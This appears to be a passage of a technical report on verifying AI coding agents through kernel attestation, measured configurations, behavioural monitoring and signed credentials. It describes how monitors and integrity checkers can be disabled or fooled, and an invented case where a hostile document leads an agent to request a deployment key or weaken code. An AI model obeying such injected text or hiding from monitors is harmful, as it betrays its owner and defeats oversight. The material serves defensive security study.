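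A complete list of approved programs would be hard to maintain on the example laptop, because coder writes and runs new programs all day. The owner could limit the check to planner, coder, the broker and the monitor. The verifier could then confirm which versions of those programs started, but not which other programs ran.

### What a measurement doesn't show

A boot measurement identifies what the machine loaded, but it doesn't detect later changes in memory. If an attacker uses a flaw in the running kernel to change its memory, the boot registers keep their old values, so the next quote will still pass with a valid signature and a fresh nonce. The nonce shows that the quote was signed recently, but the boot measurement in the quote may be weeks old.

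*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from MITRE and two companies, proposes repeating some checks while the machine runs, every 60 seconds by default. One check hashes the kernel's system call table, which determines the code that runs for each call, and compares the hash with the one taken at boot. Another compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list. An attacker who makes a change and reverses it between two checks can escape detection.

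Thomas and colleagues tested a more thorough tool, the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), which examines the kernel's code, function pointers and data structures for changes an attacker would have to make to keep control. When they loaded a test module that tampered with the kernel, the next LKIM check detected the tampering.

A full attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM used 5.05. With an attestation every 15 seconds, the machine's main application, which filters email between two networks, processed 1.3% fewer requests. Creating processes took 4.3% longer, and compiling the Linux kernel took 2.3% longer. The tests used a software TPM, so these figures don't include the delays of a physical one.

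Checking the kernel before hashing coder's configuration file makes it harder for a compromised kernel to hide a changed file. If the tool hashes the file first, the kernel could supply the approved version, and the attacker could then repair the kernel before the tool checks it. If the tool checks the kernel first, an attacker who repaired it to pass has to compromise it again in the few seconds before the file check. Thomas and colleagues assume that no attacker can do this quickly enough and time it to the attestation.

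Their design also has a circular dependency. Before LKIM runs, IMA checks that it is the right program, and LKIM then checks that the kernel, including IMA, is intact. The researchers showed that a corrupted kernel can turn IMA off, which could let an attacker replace LKIM with a program that always reports an intact kernel. They exclude attackers who tailor an attack to the attestation system in this way. A formal analysis found no other successful attack under their assumptions, but it found some when they relaxed the restrictions on the attacker.

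### Administrators, signed drivers and silent monitors

An administrator can often stop the monitor or load code into the kernel. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0230 Cortex XDR Agent* describes a flaw in a protection mechanism that let a local administrator disable the company's monitoring agent on macOS. Developers can fix such flaws, but the owner still has to limit who gets administrator rights. Planner and coder should run without administrator rights, because otherwise an attacker could use a prompt injection to tamper with the monitor through coder.

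A flawed driver can give similar power to an attacker who can't load their own code into the kernel. Drivers are software that operates devices, and many run in kernel mode. Windows normally requires these drivers to be signed, but a correctly signed driver may contain a flaw that lets another program change kernel memory. An attacker can install the genuine driver on a machine that never needed it and exploit the flaw. A valid signature therefore doesn't guarantee that kernel code is safe, and the fix is to refuse drivers with known flaws even if they are correctly signed.

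Someone can also disable a monitor without touching the kernel. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Flaw Lets Standard Users Disable EDR and MDM* reports that in 2026 researchers at XM Cyber silently disabled endpoint security agents on macOS from an ordinary account. The article says that the two vendors it names have responded with fixes or added protections, and that other developers can prevent the problem by validating the caller's identity when it connects instead of relying on a cached signature.

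When a monitor is disabled, the lack of events looks the same as when nothing is happening on the machine. Refusing requests after losing contact with the monitor helps against an attacker who only stops it, but a compromised kernel could keep the monitor running and hide particular events from it.

### Checking an eBPF monitor

Linux verifies an eBPF program when it loads the program, mainly to check that it can't crash the kernel or read memory it shouldn't. Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, argues that monitors built from these programs need their own integrity checks because this verification happens only once. An attacker with administrator rights or a kernel flaw could later change the program in memory, alter the tables it uses or redirect the hooks that call it, and the signature on the program's file would still be valid. He reports that his company's testers saw malicious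 activity escape detection because someone had silently disabled the eBPF program that logged system calls.

Fuhriman works for Invary, which sells this kind of check and helped write the MITRE draft, and he gives no figures for how often such attacks occur. But the technical argument doesn't depend on his employer or on how common the attacks are. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that hashing the kernel's fixed tables doesn't reveal hooks an attacker attaches to other kernel functions. To find those, a checker has to list the active hooks and compare them with the expected ones. Their four kinds of kernel evidence don't include a separate check of eBPF programs.

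The checker, LKIM, may have the same weakness. Its current version gets its information through eBPF, so Thomas and colleagues concede that a rootkit (malicious code hidden in the kernel) could give it false answers if the rootkit's author knew which queries to expect. An older version ran in a separate virtual machine and read the kernel's memory from outside, so the kernel couldn't falsify the data. The researchers recommend returning to that arrangement.

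The broker can run an easier, partial test by starting a harmless program at random times and checking whether the monitor records it. This would reveal a monitor that has stopped working, but not one that omits only the attacker's processes.

### Repairs at the kernel and below it

A driver blocklist is the easiest of the common fixes. Windows refuses to load drivers that match Microsoft's list. The list can't cover flaws that nobody has reported, and blocking a driver may disable a device or program that needs it.

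Hypervisor-protected code integrity, which Windows calls memory integrity, checks kernel code from a hypervisor, software that runs below the operating system and controls its access to memory. The hypervisor lets the kernel execute a page of memory only if the code on that page has passed a signature check, and it doesn't let the kernel write to a page it can execute. Even an attacker who controls the kernel therefore can't add new kernel code or modify existing code.

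The attacker can still change the kernel's data when memory integrity is on. If a monitor depends on a list of functions that the kernel calls when a process starts, removing the monitor's entry from that list could disable it without changing any code. Memory integrity also prevents some older drivers from working and slows processors that lack hardware support for it.

A confidential virtual machine protects against the owner of the physical computer. Processors with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX encrypt the virtual machine's memory and prevent the host's hypervisor from reading it. The processor also signs a report containing a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, which a remote verifier can check. So a cloud provider's administrator can't simply read an agent's secrets from memory or replace its software undetected.

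This doesn't protect the kernel inside the virtual machine from its own inputs. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux running there is as vulnerable to rootkits as Linux running directly on hardware. They suggest using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to give LKIM read-only access to the kernel's memory and deny the kernel access to LKIM's memory. That would remove the circular dependency, but they haven't implemented it.

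### Omega's layers

Omega, which Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe, runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and divides the software among three privilege levels:

- **Level 0** holds a small trusted monitor, which sets the memory permissions of the other levels and provides a virtual TPM.
- **Level 1** holds the platform, which includes a Linux kernel, and the orchestrator that starts agents and checks their tool calls.
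- **Level 2** holds the agents and the language model service.

The monitor measures the platform during boot, and the platform can't change those measurements later because it has no access to the monitor's memory. In the laptop example, coder would run at level 2, and the broker's checks on its requests would belong to level 1.

Omega measures components in layers to avoid repeating slow measurements for every request. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. A user first checks the processor's report, the platform's measurements and a separate report from the graphics processor. Omega hashes the model and the agent when somebody first uses them and keeps the results. For later requests, it adds only the hashes of the new input, the user's policy and the output.

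| What Omega attests | Time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| User's input and output | About 0.2 seconds |

The first three take 25.5 seconds together. If a user then makes 100 requests with the same platform, model and agent, the average is 25.5/100 + 0.2 ≈ 0.46 seconds per request.

Running agents in Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine. It took 7% longer on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than containers, neither of which protects the agent from the cloud provider. These comparisons exclude the time Omega spends on measurements.

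Bodea and colleagues evaluated a prototype that lacked the isolation between privilege levels, and they ran it without trusted boot. From a separate test, they estimated that switching between levels would add no more than 0.03% to an agent's running time. This is plausible because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, but it doesn't show whether the isolation works.

An automated prover checked the attestation protocol and confirmed that a valid report means a genuine Omega instance computed the result, provided the hardware's attestation works correctly. Omega assumes a component continues to behave according to its measurement and doesn't defend against a compromise after it is measured. If an attacker changed the Linux kernel at level 1 while it was running, the monitor would still protect the original measurements, but the orchestrator's decisions and logs could be false.

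### What works on an ordinary laptop

The table shows where each repair is available.

| Repair | Availability on a laptop | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Most recent PCs and Macs | An attack through signed software with a flaw |
| TPM quotes to a remote verifier | Most recent PCs, with extra software; Macs have no TPM | Changes in memory after boot |
| Driver blocklist | Windows 11, on by default | Use of a flawed driver that isn't on the list |
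| Memory integrity | Windows 11 with compatible hardware and drivers | Changes to kernel data |
| Repeated kernel checks | Linux, with specialised tools | Brief changes and rootkits tailored to the tool |
| Confidential virtual machine | No, it needs a server processor | An attack on the kernel inside it |
| Omega | No, it needs a server processor and a suitable graphics processor | A later compromise of the platform |

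Macs with Apple processors protect kernel code in hardware, and they load third-party kernel extensions only after the owner lowers a security setting from the recovery system. Most Linux distributions block unsigned kernel modules when secure boot is on, but Linux desktops have no widely used equivalent of Windows' memory integrity feature.

These protections make a kernel compromise harder, but none of them makes it safe to keep the deployment key on the laptop. The owner could move the broker and the key to another machine, which would check a quote before each deployment and carry out the deployment itself. An attacker who later compromised the laptop's kernel could still send false requests, but couldn't copy the key from memory.

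## Why signed code does not settle how an agent behaves

Premise 6 is that code identity is enough to decide what a process may do. This fails for an interpreter such as Python because the signature covers the interpreter but not the script. It can fail for coder even when every file involved is signed, because coder takes instructions from text it reads while working.

### A signed interpreter and an unsigned script

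Suppose coder writes a Python script and runs it a second later. The kernel records that an approved copy of Python ran, and the broker applies the same Python rule to this unsigned script as to one that a colleague reviewed last year.

On Linux, whether IMA can check the script before it runs depends on how coder starts it. If coder executes the script file directly, the kernel opens the file itself, and IMA can check it first. If coder starts Python and passes the script's path as an argument, the kernel checks Python and treats the script as ordinary data. *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a discussion on the Python developers' forum, lists this case among the gaps in IMA's coverage, along with imported modules and interactive use.

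Linux 6.14 added a way for interpreters to have the kernel check a script before they run it. According to *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*, Linus Torvalds merged the change in January 2025. The interpreter opens the script and then makes the execveat system call with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag. The kernel runs the checks it would make before executing that file, including file permissions and the rules of security modules such as IMA, and returns the result without executing the file.

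Two security bits, which child processes inherit, determine what the interpreter should do with the result. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes the four combinations:

| SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE | SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE | Script file that fails the check | Code typed in or passed as an argument | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs | Runs | The default, useful for finding problems before enforcement |
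| On | Off | Refused | Runs | Sessions of trusted users who might run a bad script by accident |
| Off | On | Runs | Refused | Services whose scripts another mechanism verifies |
| On | On | Refused | Refused | System services that run only trusted scripts |

A process can set these bits without special privilege and lock them so that nobody can clear them later. Planner could therefore set and lock both just before loading coder, and every interpreter that coder started would inherit them.

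### What the check misses

The kernel does not stop an interpreter from ignoring the bits, and few interpreters seem to check them yet. The developer who asked for support in CPython, the standard Python interpreter, found no progress elsewhere except an open issue for Perl. One respondent doubted that CPython would adopt the check for now, because users would expect complete coverage, which the project lacks the staff to promise. The respondent suggested building a custom interpreter with audit hooks, which let added code inspect what Python is about to run.

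Specialised systems are further ahead. Salaün (2024), in *[PATCH v23 0/8] Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, notes that CLIP OS, a hardened Linux system, has used the original version of the idea for more than a decade, and links to a proof of concept for Python. The small C library musl still lacked the call in mid-2026, when Soss (2026), in *[PATCH v2] add execveat syscall wrapper*, proposed adding it. On an ordinary laptop, planner should assume that Python ignores the bits until a test shows otherwise.

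Even a cooperating interpreter can check only code that comes from a file. Salaün wants the same restrictions to apply whether a user executes a script directly, names it as an argument, redirects it into Python's input or runs it as a module. He sees no reliable way to identify the origin of code that arrives as the text of an argument or through a pipe from another program, so a secure system has to be able to forbid it. Coding agents often run short pieces of code this way. If planner sets only the first bit, code that Python would refuse as a file can still run as an argument, but setting both bits takes away a tool that coder needs for much of its legitimate work.

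The result of the kernel's check also depends on which files the system treats as executable. On most laptops, coder can mark its own new script as executable, and the check then succeeds. The Linux kernel documentation therefore requires that only trusted code be executable and that its integrity be protected in some way. IMA appraisal could provide that, but coder could then no longer run the scripts it writes. The mechanism suits a deployment tool with a fixed set of scripts much better than it suits coder.

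In a companion patch, *[PATCH v23 2/8] security* (2024), Salaün adds that the bits make sense only if the process and all its parents are trusted, because a parent could run its own malicious code or hide the bits from its children. Coder is the interpreter's parent, so this assumption is in doubt if a hostile document can redirect coder.

A script can also change after the kernel approves it and before the interpreter reads it. Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed letting an interpreter block writes to the file in the meantime. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, rejected the idea because it would let programs make arbitrary files unwritable, and argued that the interpreters should change instead. Salaün agreed that it wasn't a good approach. Others in the thread pointed out that files under fs-verity are already read-only, and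 that IMA's measurement log records a violation if somebody opens a measured file for writing while another process is reading it. But Roberto Sassu, who works on IMA, found that the log would not record a violation if the writer opened the file before the check, and he proposed an additional test to catch this case.

### What determines coder's behaviour

Suppose that Python and coder both run only signed files. Coder's next action still depends on several things outside its program:

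| Influence on coder | Where it usually is | Does coder's signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A provider's server, or a large file on the laptop | Not on a server; a local file needs its own check |
| System prompt, the standing instructions given to the model | The program, a separate file or a server | Only if it ships inside the signed program |
| Tools | Other programs and services | No |
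| Configuration | Files and environment variables | Usually not |
| Text read during the task | Source code, web pages, issues and tool output | No |

Otsuka and colleagues separate the identity of a running process from the identity of the agent in it. They define the agent by its system prompt, persona, tools and credentials, all of which can change while the model and the program stay the same. Some agents keep the persona in an editable file, such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md. The process's identity distinguishes one running copy from another but does not guarantee what a copy will do next.

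A model can also produce different outputs from identical inputs, so even a complete record of everything in the table would not let the broker calculate coder's next request.

### Coder before and after a hostile document

In this invented example, the developer asks coder to repair a failing test. The task may end in a deployment, so planner's policy lets coder have the deployment key. At 10:08, coder opens the documentation for a package the project uses and follows an instruction that an attacker placed there for agents.

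| What the broker can establish | 10:07 | 10:09 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Process 4212, same occurrence | Process 4212, same occurrence |
| Lineage | Created by planner | Created by planner |
| Code identity | Approved hash, valid signature | Approved hash, valid signature |
| Kernel's integrity | Passed the last check | Passed the last check |
| Request | Token for reading source code | Deployment key |

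Only the request differs, and coder would send the same request at the end of an honest task. Running the checks more often doesn't help, because the program hasn't changed. The kernel may have recorded that coder opened the document, but coder opens hundreds of files a day, and the record contains the file's path but not the meaning of its text.

The broker therefore needs evidence of another kind. Researchers have tried two approaches, and each repairs part of premise 6.

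### Measuring the model, the prompt and the tools

One approach extends measurement from the program to the agent's configuration. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a checkpoint outside the language model that every request to an agent must pass. It first verifies the requester's key and certificate. Before the agent's model runs, it then compares three things with approved values:

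- which model the agent is using
- which code implements each pinned tool, identified by its module and function name
- the SHA-256 hash of the system prompt

A mismatch stops the request. Two other parts of the system check each database read or write against fixed rules and record the permitted ones in a signed log.

Nguyen and Husain tested this in a simulation of eight universities' offices, with agents for admissions, financial aid and similar work. They ran 14 kinds of attack against five language models. Each attack had five wordings and three repetitions per model, which makes 75 trials. Five judge models voted on whether the system had stopped each attack. Adding the configuration check had these effects:

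| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool replaces the approved one | 81% | 100% |
| Somebody edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Data that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction | 52% | 52% |

A comparison in ordinary code should achieve the first three results, which matter because none of these attacks changes the agent's key or certificate. The replacement model did its job, so its behaviour gave no sign of the swap. In the last row, prompt injection, the approved model reads the hostile text with its approved prompt and tools in place, so every comparison finds a match. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the system does not defend against this attack.

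With all the blocking checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. That average gives each of the 14 kinds of attack equal weight, and only one is prompt injection, so a collection with more injection attacks would give a lower figure. For three of the attacks, the researchers inferred some of the values from how the checks work. On the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Results for cases that no check addressed varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between runs, which the researchers treat as noise.

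Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the system (92% of 90 trials) as without it (91%). The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, far less time than a call to a language model takes.

The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are older or smaller than the leading models of 2026. How often an attack succeeds without defences depends heavily on the model. Two of the five never resisted the prompt injection, while another resisted it in 93% of trials. Those rates probably don't carry over to a current agent, but comparing two hashes gives the same result whatever the model.

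ATI does not measure the agent's program, its container or the host computer. In the simulation, the checks run in the same process as the agent. In the released software, the agent's host reports the configuration, so a compromised host can report approved values while running something else. The kernel evidence that the broker already collects could partly fill this gap by showing that an approved program produced the report on a machine that passed its own checks.

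The method would be difficult to apply to coder in practice. If coder's model runs on a provider's server, the laptop can report which model coder requested, but it can't hash the model that answered. Many agents also add the date or a project's instructions to the system prompt, which changes its hash. Planner could have only the fixed part hashed and treat the rest as untrusted text. A tool check based on names would presumably miss an altered function that kept its name, so planner should also compare hashes of the tools' code.

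### Checking actions against the job

The other approach starts from what the agent does. Li and colleagues, who described the hijacked authorized agent, built AEGIS to detect one on a high-performance computing cluster, where many researchers share machines and files. Their method, which they call behavioural attestation, uses the agent's actions as evidence and a profile of what its job permits as the reference value.

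A profile can limit the files an agent may use, the servers it may contact, the tools it may run, its computing resources, and its exchange of data with other agents. A person can write the profile from scratch or from a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job ID in Slurm, the cluster's job scheduler, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile.

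The system then works in a cycle:

1. An eBPF monitor on each machine records the agent's file openings, reads, writes, network connections, data sent and program loads through execve, but not those through execveat.
2. Every second, by default, the machine signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks for one agent writing a file that another soon reads, which may indicate that two agents are passing data between them.
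4. If it finds a violation, AEGIS slows the job, withdraws its access to files, suspends it or ends it, depending on the severity.

Li and colleagues tested the working system on one 256-core machine with four attacks. The hostile instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary directory shared with another user's job, or a compromised tool, and in the fourth attack several agents cooperated to remove data. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The delay depended on how often the machine sent evidence:

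| Interval between bundles | Median time to detection | Verifier's use of the processor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

The delay is half the interval because the researchers started each attack midway through an interval. An attack that began just after a bundle would go undetected for almost the full interval.

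The AEGIS paper compares AEGIS with other defences by replaying four attacks in a controlled program. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two of the attacks. Analysing each agent separately detected none. Removing any one of AEGIS's four specialised checks made it miss one attack, and rules about file paths alone detected none. One of the four checks, which searches for known patterns of injected text, is off by default, so AEGIS would have detected three of the four attacks with its default settings.

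AEGIS raised no false alarms in six legitimate workflows, but these contained only 42 actions in total. If the actions were independent and typical, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action at the 95% confidence level, since 0.93⁴² ≈ 0.05. Coder may take hundreds of actions a day, so planner's owner would need a much longer trial before letting such a system stop work automatically.

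### What happens before detection

AEGIS detects a violation after it has begun. At the one-second setting, the four attacks had sent medians of 68, 50, 519 and 503 bytes by the time the verifier reacted. That is a negligible loss for a large scientific data set, but an Ed25519 private key, a common type, is 32 bytes long, so the deployment key could leave the laptop before the first alarm.

The broker is better placed because it can apply the profile before it answers. If today's job is to repair a test and the profile doesn't include deployment, the broker can refuse coder's request at 10:09 even though coder's identity is valid. For actions that don't go through the broker, planner would need a control that acts before they happen, such as the approval step that Apple's descendants client allows.

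### Harmful actions that the job permits

A profile can't separate an honest action from a harmful one when the job allows both. Suppose the hostile document leads coder to weaken a password check in the code it is repairing. Coder opens files in the project, edits them and runs the tests, all of which the job requires. If the job also includes deployment, coder may then legitimately request the key and deploy the weakened code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action in a gap left by the profile is not a violation, and recommend that people review profiles when the stakes are high. Review can narrow coder's permissions, but it can't remove the permission to edit the code coder is repairing.

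Nguyen and Husain met the same difficulty in their simulation. In one attack, an agent's request combined private records from two offices and looked exactly like a legitimate task. They let such requests through and flagged them in the log for a person to examine. The share of these attacks stopped was 31% with no defences and 32% with all defences on.

The flagged entry identifies the agent that made the request and the model that acted. The owner can then withdraw the agent's credentials and examine what else it did, but the agent has already read the records. Likewise, if coder deploys the weakened code, the broker's evidence will correctly show that planner's own copy of coder did it.

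## From a local check to a credential a remote service accepts

The broker can query the laptop's kernel about coder because it runs on the same laptop. A deployment server in a data centre can't, because it receives bytes over a network, and if it queried the laptop about which process sent them, any program there could answer. If the owner moves the deployment key off the laptop to protect it from a compromised kernel, the server that now holds the key can't make the broker's check.

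In the usual solution, a trusted component on the laptop examines the process, and the server receives a signed result. The server can check the signature, but it can't repeat the examination. The designs below differ in which component examines the process, where they keep the signing key and what the signature covers.

### SPIRE: a credential for a process that matches a rule

SPIRE, which guards against reused process numbers as described earlier, consists of a central server and a SPIRE agent on each machine. The SPIRE agent is a background service, not an AI agent. The server is a certificate authority, and SPIFFE calls the short-lived credentials that it signs SVIDs (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Documents). Applied to coder, the procedure in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* works as follows:

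1. An administrator registers a rule on the server. The rule connects an identity, such as spiffe://example.com/coder, with the properties a process must have to receive it.
2. The SPIRE agent proves to the server which machine it is on. A rented cloud machine can present an identity document from the cloud provider. The laptop could use a private key in its TPM, or a join token, which is a secret that an administrator supplies at installation and that expires after one use.
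3. The server gives the SPIRE agent its own credential and sends it the rules for that machine. The SPIRE agent then obtains an SVID for each rule and stores it.
4. Coder connects to the SPIRE agent through a Unix domain socket.
5. The SPIRE agent gets the caller's process number from the kernel. Its plug-ins use the number to look up properties such as the user, the group and the program's path.
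6. If these properties satisfy a rule, the SPIRE agent gives coder the SVID for that rule.
7. Coder presents the SVID to the deployment server, which checks the signature with the SPIRE server's public key.

The SVID can therefore exist before coder starts. The local check only determines which process receives it.

A process satisfies a rule if the plug-ins found that it has every property in the rule. The fewer properties a rule lists, the more processes can satisfy it. On the example laptop, planner, coder and the interpreter share a user account, so a rule that lists only that account would match all three. SPIRE's Unix plug-in can also supply the program's SHA-256 hash if the administrator turns that option on. The table shows which processes would receive coder's identity under three possible rules.

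| Rule requires | Planner | Planner's coder | Python interpreter | Copy of coder started by hand | Altered program at coder's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User and path | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| User, path and hash | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All three rules accept the copy started by hand, because none of these properties identifies the process's creator. SPIRE accepts custom plug-ins, so the laptop's owner could write one that traces the caller back to planner and reports the result as another property. The plug-in would need the same creation records as the broker does.

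An SVID can be an X.509 certificate or a JSON Web Token (JWT). With a certificate, coder also receives the matching private key, which it uses to prove its identity when it connects to the server. A JWT is a signed token that anyone with a copy can present. Either way, coder can copy what it receives. If a hostile document leads it to send the private key to another computer, that computer can act as coder until the certificate expires. The credential therefore shows the deployment server that some process recently satisfied the rule, but not that this process sent the current request.

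Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker with administrator rights on a machine can obtain SPIRE identities meant for other processes there, because SPIRE assumes the machine is trusted. The team recommends treating every identity assigned to such a machine as compromised. To reduce the risk, it recommends hardening machines, restricting administrator access and avoiding rules that rely on easily faked properties.

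### App Attest: a key that the app can't copy

App Attest keeps an app's private key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple devices. The app can sign with the key but can't read it. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), a talk for developers, describes three stages.

First, the app has the system create a key pair. It receives a key ID, which is a hash of the public key.

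Next, the app's server sends a nonce as a challenge, and the device sends data about its hardware to Apple. Apple checks the data and returns an attestation. The server verifies Apple's certificate chain, the challenge, the key ID and the app's identity, which combines the developer's team identifier with the app's own identifier. It then stores the public key.

After that, the app can sign individual requests. Apple calls each signed statement an assertion. Let *d* be the request together with a new challenge from the server, and let *a* be the data that App Attest adds, including the app's identity and a counter. The signature is

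*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*a* ‖ H(*d*))).

The server recomputes the hash and verifies *s* with the stored public key. If somebody changes "read" to "deploy" in transit, H(*d*) changes and verification fails. The counter must increase with each assertion, so if the last valid one was numbered 41, the server rejects any later one numbered 41 or lower. The device contacts Apple for the attestation but produces assertions without contacting Apple.

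On a Mac, the attestation also includes the conditions under which the key can be used. Apple's policy requires System Integrity Protection and Full Security, a startup setting that verifies the operating system. If an attacker turns off System Integrity Protection to modify the app or the App Attest framework, the server can see this in the attestation. The server therefore learns a little about the state of the Mac, but far less than it could learn about a PC from a TPM quote and its log.

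According to the talk, the Secure Enclave enforces these conditions when it collects the attestation. In September 2026, a developer asked in Apple's *App Attest & DeviceCheck* forum whether the Secure Enclave itself does this or ordinary system software just reads the setting. The forum's listing shows no reply. The answer matters because a compromised system could falsify a setting that its own software reports.

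A genuine app can also sign on behalf of somebody else. An Apple engineer, replying to Lou in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, describes a device that runs the real app only to produce attestations for illegitimate copies on other devices. The other devices can't use its private key, so it would have to keep signing for them. Apple helps find such devices with a fraud metric, which gives the approximate number of keys an app has attested on one device over the past 30 days. An unusually high number is a reason to investigate. The metric would not reveal a hijacked coder that gets a genuine app to sign a single harmful request.

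### What macOS 27 supports

App Attest first became available on Macs with macOS 27, but Apple's statements about which programs can use it are inconsistent. The talk lists macOS 27 among the supported platforms and gives two kinds of app extension as examples of where it works. In the forum thread *macOS support?*, an Apple engineer writes that App Attest will work the same on all Apple platforms, and that an iPad app running on a Mac should be able to use it.

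Other engineers gave narrower answers. One wrote in *AppAttest for MacOS27* that extensions are not supported on macOS and that only the main app can create and use keys. Another wrote in *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27* that support is limited to full Mac apps running in a user context, which excludes system extensions and daemons (background services). Apple's *isSupported* reference page still stated in August 2026 that no app on a Mac could use App Attest.

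These statements all predate the release. The best evidence about the released system is a developer's October 2026 post in the same forum as the question about System Integrity Protection. On macOS 27.0.1, the developer's native Mac app created a key and received an attestation. The attestation was marked for production although the developer had requested the test environment, so the developer's server rejected it before checking the signature. The post shows that the service responds to a full app, but not that a server has verified the result.

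| Type of program | Evidence | Likely status in macOS 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Mac app in a user's session | An Apple engineer's answer and the developer's report from 27.0.1 | Supported |
| iPad app running on a Mac | An Apple engineer's answer before release | Probably supported |
| App extension | An Apple engineer's answer before release, which contradicts the examples in the talk | Probably not supported |
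| Daemon or system extension | An Apple engineer's answer before release | Probably not supported |
| Command-line tool | A working demonstration, described below, though the engineer excluded programs that are not apps | Unclear |

The broker is a daemon, so it probably can't use App Attest. Planner could, if its publisher distributes it as a full app. Planner might then sign a statement that process 4212, running an approved release of coder, has requested a deployment. The server could verify that a genuine copy of planner made the statement, but it would have to trust that planner examined coder correctly.

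### Labelling requests from people and agents

Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrates a design of this kind for Amazon Web Services (AWS). When an agent runs on an engineer's laptop, it normally uses the engineer's cloud credentials, so the cloud's log attributes its actions to the engineer. Steele wanted CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests, to distinguish the two. His demonstration, published in December 2026, works as follows:

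1. When the AWS tools on a Mac need credentials, they call a signed client program that Steele supplies.
2. The client checks whether an agent started it. Agents leave identifying environment variables for the tools they launch. Claude Code, for example, sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID, and Amp, another coding agent, sets AMP_THREAD_ID.
3. The client reports the result to an identity provider, a service that Steele runs. It authenticates the connection with a key in the Secure Enclave that no other application can use.
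4. The identity provider issues a signed token that includes the result.
5. AWS accepts the token, and a new AWS feature called trusted identity propagation copies the result into CloudTrail.

Steele's sample log entry lists the agent as "amp" and includes the agent's session identifier and the Mac's serial number. An investigator looking into a missing storage bucket could use the session identifier to find the conversation that led to its deletion.

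The identity provider has cryptographic evidence that the request came from Steele's client. He credits App Attest with making this possible on a Mac, because an agent can no longer substitute a client that gives a false answer. In his account of the implementation, he doesn't explain how a command-line program gets an attestation when Apple restricts App Attest to full apps. One possibility is packaging the program inside an app.

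The evidence about the agent is much weaker. Environment variables are unsigned text that a parent process passes to its child, so a valid request shows only whether the genuine client found a variable it recognised, such as AMP_THREAD_ID. Finding one is reasonably good evidence of an agent, since ordinary programs have little reason to set it. But if the client finds none, it labels the request as a person's, which is wrong when the request came from an agent that the client doesn't recognise or that conceals itself.

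Steele calls the detection best-effort and says a particularly malicious agent could evade it. He considers engineers' laptops only semi-trusted and describes the design as "more for improving operations, rather than locking things down". He also cautions that an AI system wrote all the code and that he hasn't reviewed it closely.

Steele suggests that an AWS policy could use the label to let a person read certain files and refuse the same request from an agent. This would restrain an agent that identifies itself, but a hijacked agent would gain access by hiding that it is an agent. It would be safer to give every request the agent's permissions by default and add more only when there is positive evidence of a person. Steele mentions Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, as a possible addition for sensitive roles. The client could also determine its ancestry from the kernel's records of process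 creation, which are harder for an agent to alter than its own environment variables.

The demonstration protects stored credentials well. The client encrypts them with a second key in the Secure Enclave, so an agent can't just read them from the disk. The encryption also ties each credential to the role and the detection result, so if the client stored a credential for a person and later detects an agent, it can't decrypt that credential for the agent.

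### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, would let a remote service check what a person has authorised an agent to do. It is modelled on passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate hardware-protected key for each website. The browser determines which site a passkey signature is for, so a user can't accidentally sign in to an imitation site. An agent can't use passkeys alone because each use requires a gesture from a person.

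In the proposal, a separate daemon holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. It runs outside the agent's account or sandbox and uses the earlier lineage check to sign only for processes it launched. The program that manages the agent's network connections reads the service's address from the live connection and passes it to the daemon. If a hostile document leads coder to contact an attacker's server, the daemon has no key for that address, and a signature made for one service won't work at another.

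The daemon also tells the service how well the platform protects the key, using four assurance levels (AL):

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment, such as a confidential virtual machine, protects the key and isolates the agent's code |
| AL2 | Dedicated hardware, such as a TPM or the Secure Enclave, protects the key, but nothing isolates the other software |
| AL1 | The operating system stores the key without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity |
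| AL0 | The key is in ordinary software |

A package registry could, for example, require AL2 and a person's approval for every new release. Ganesan expects a developer's machine to reach AL2. At that level, an honest coder and a hijacked one have the same rating, because the rating applies to the key.

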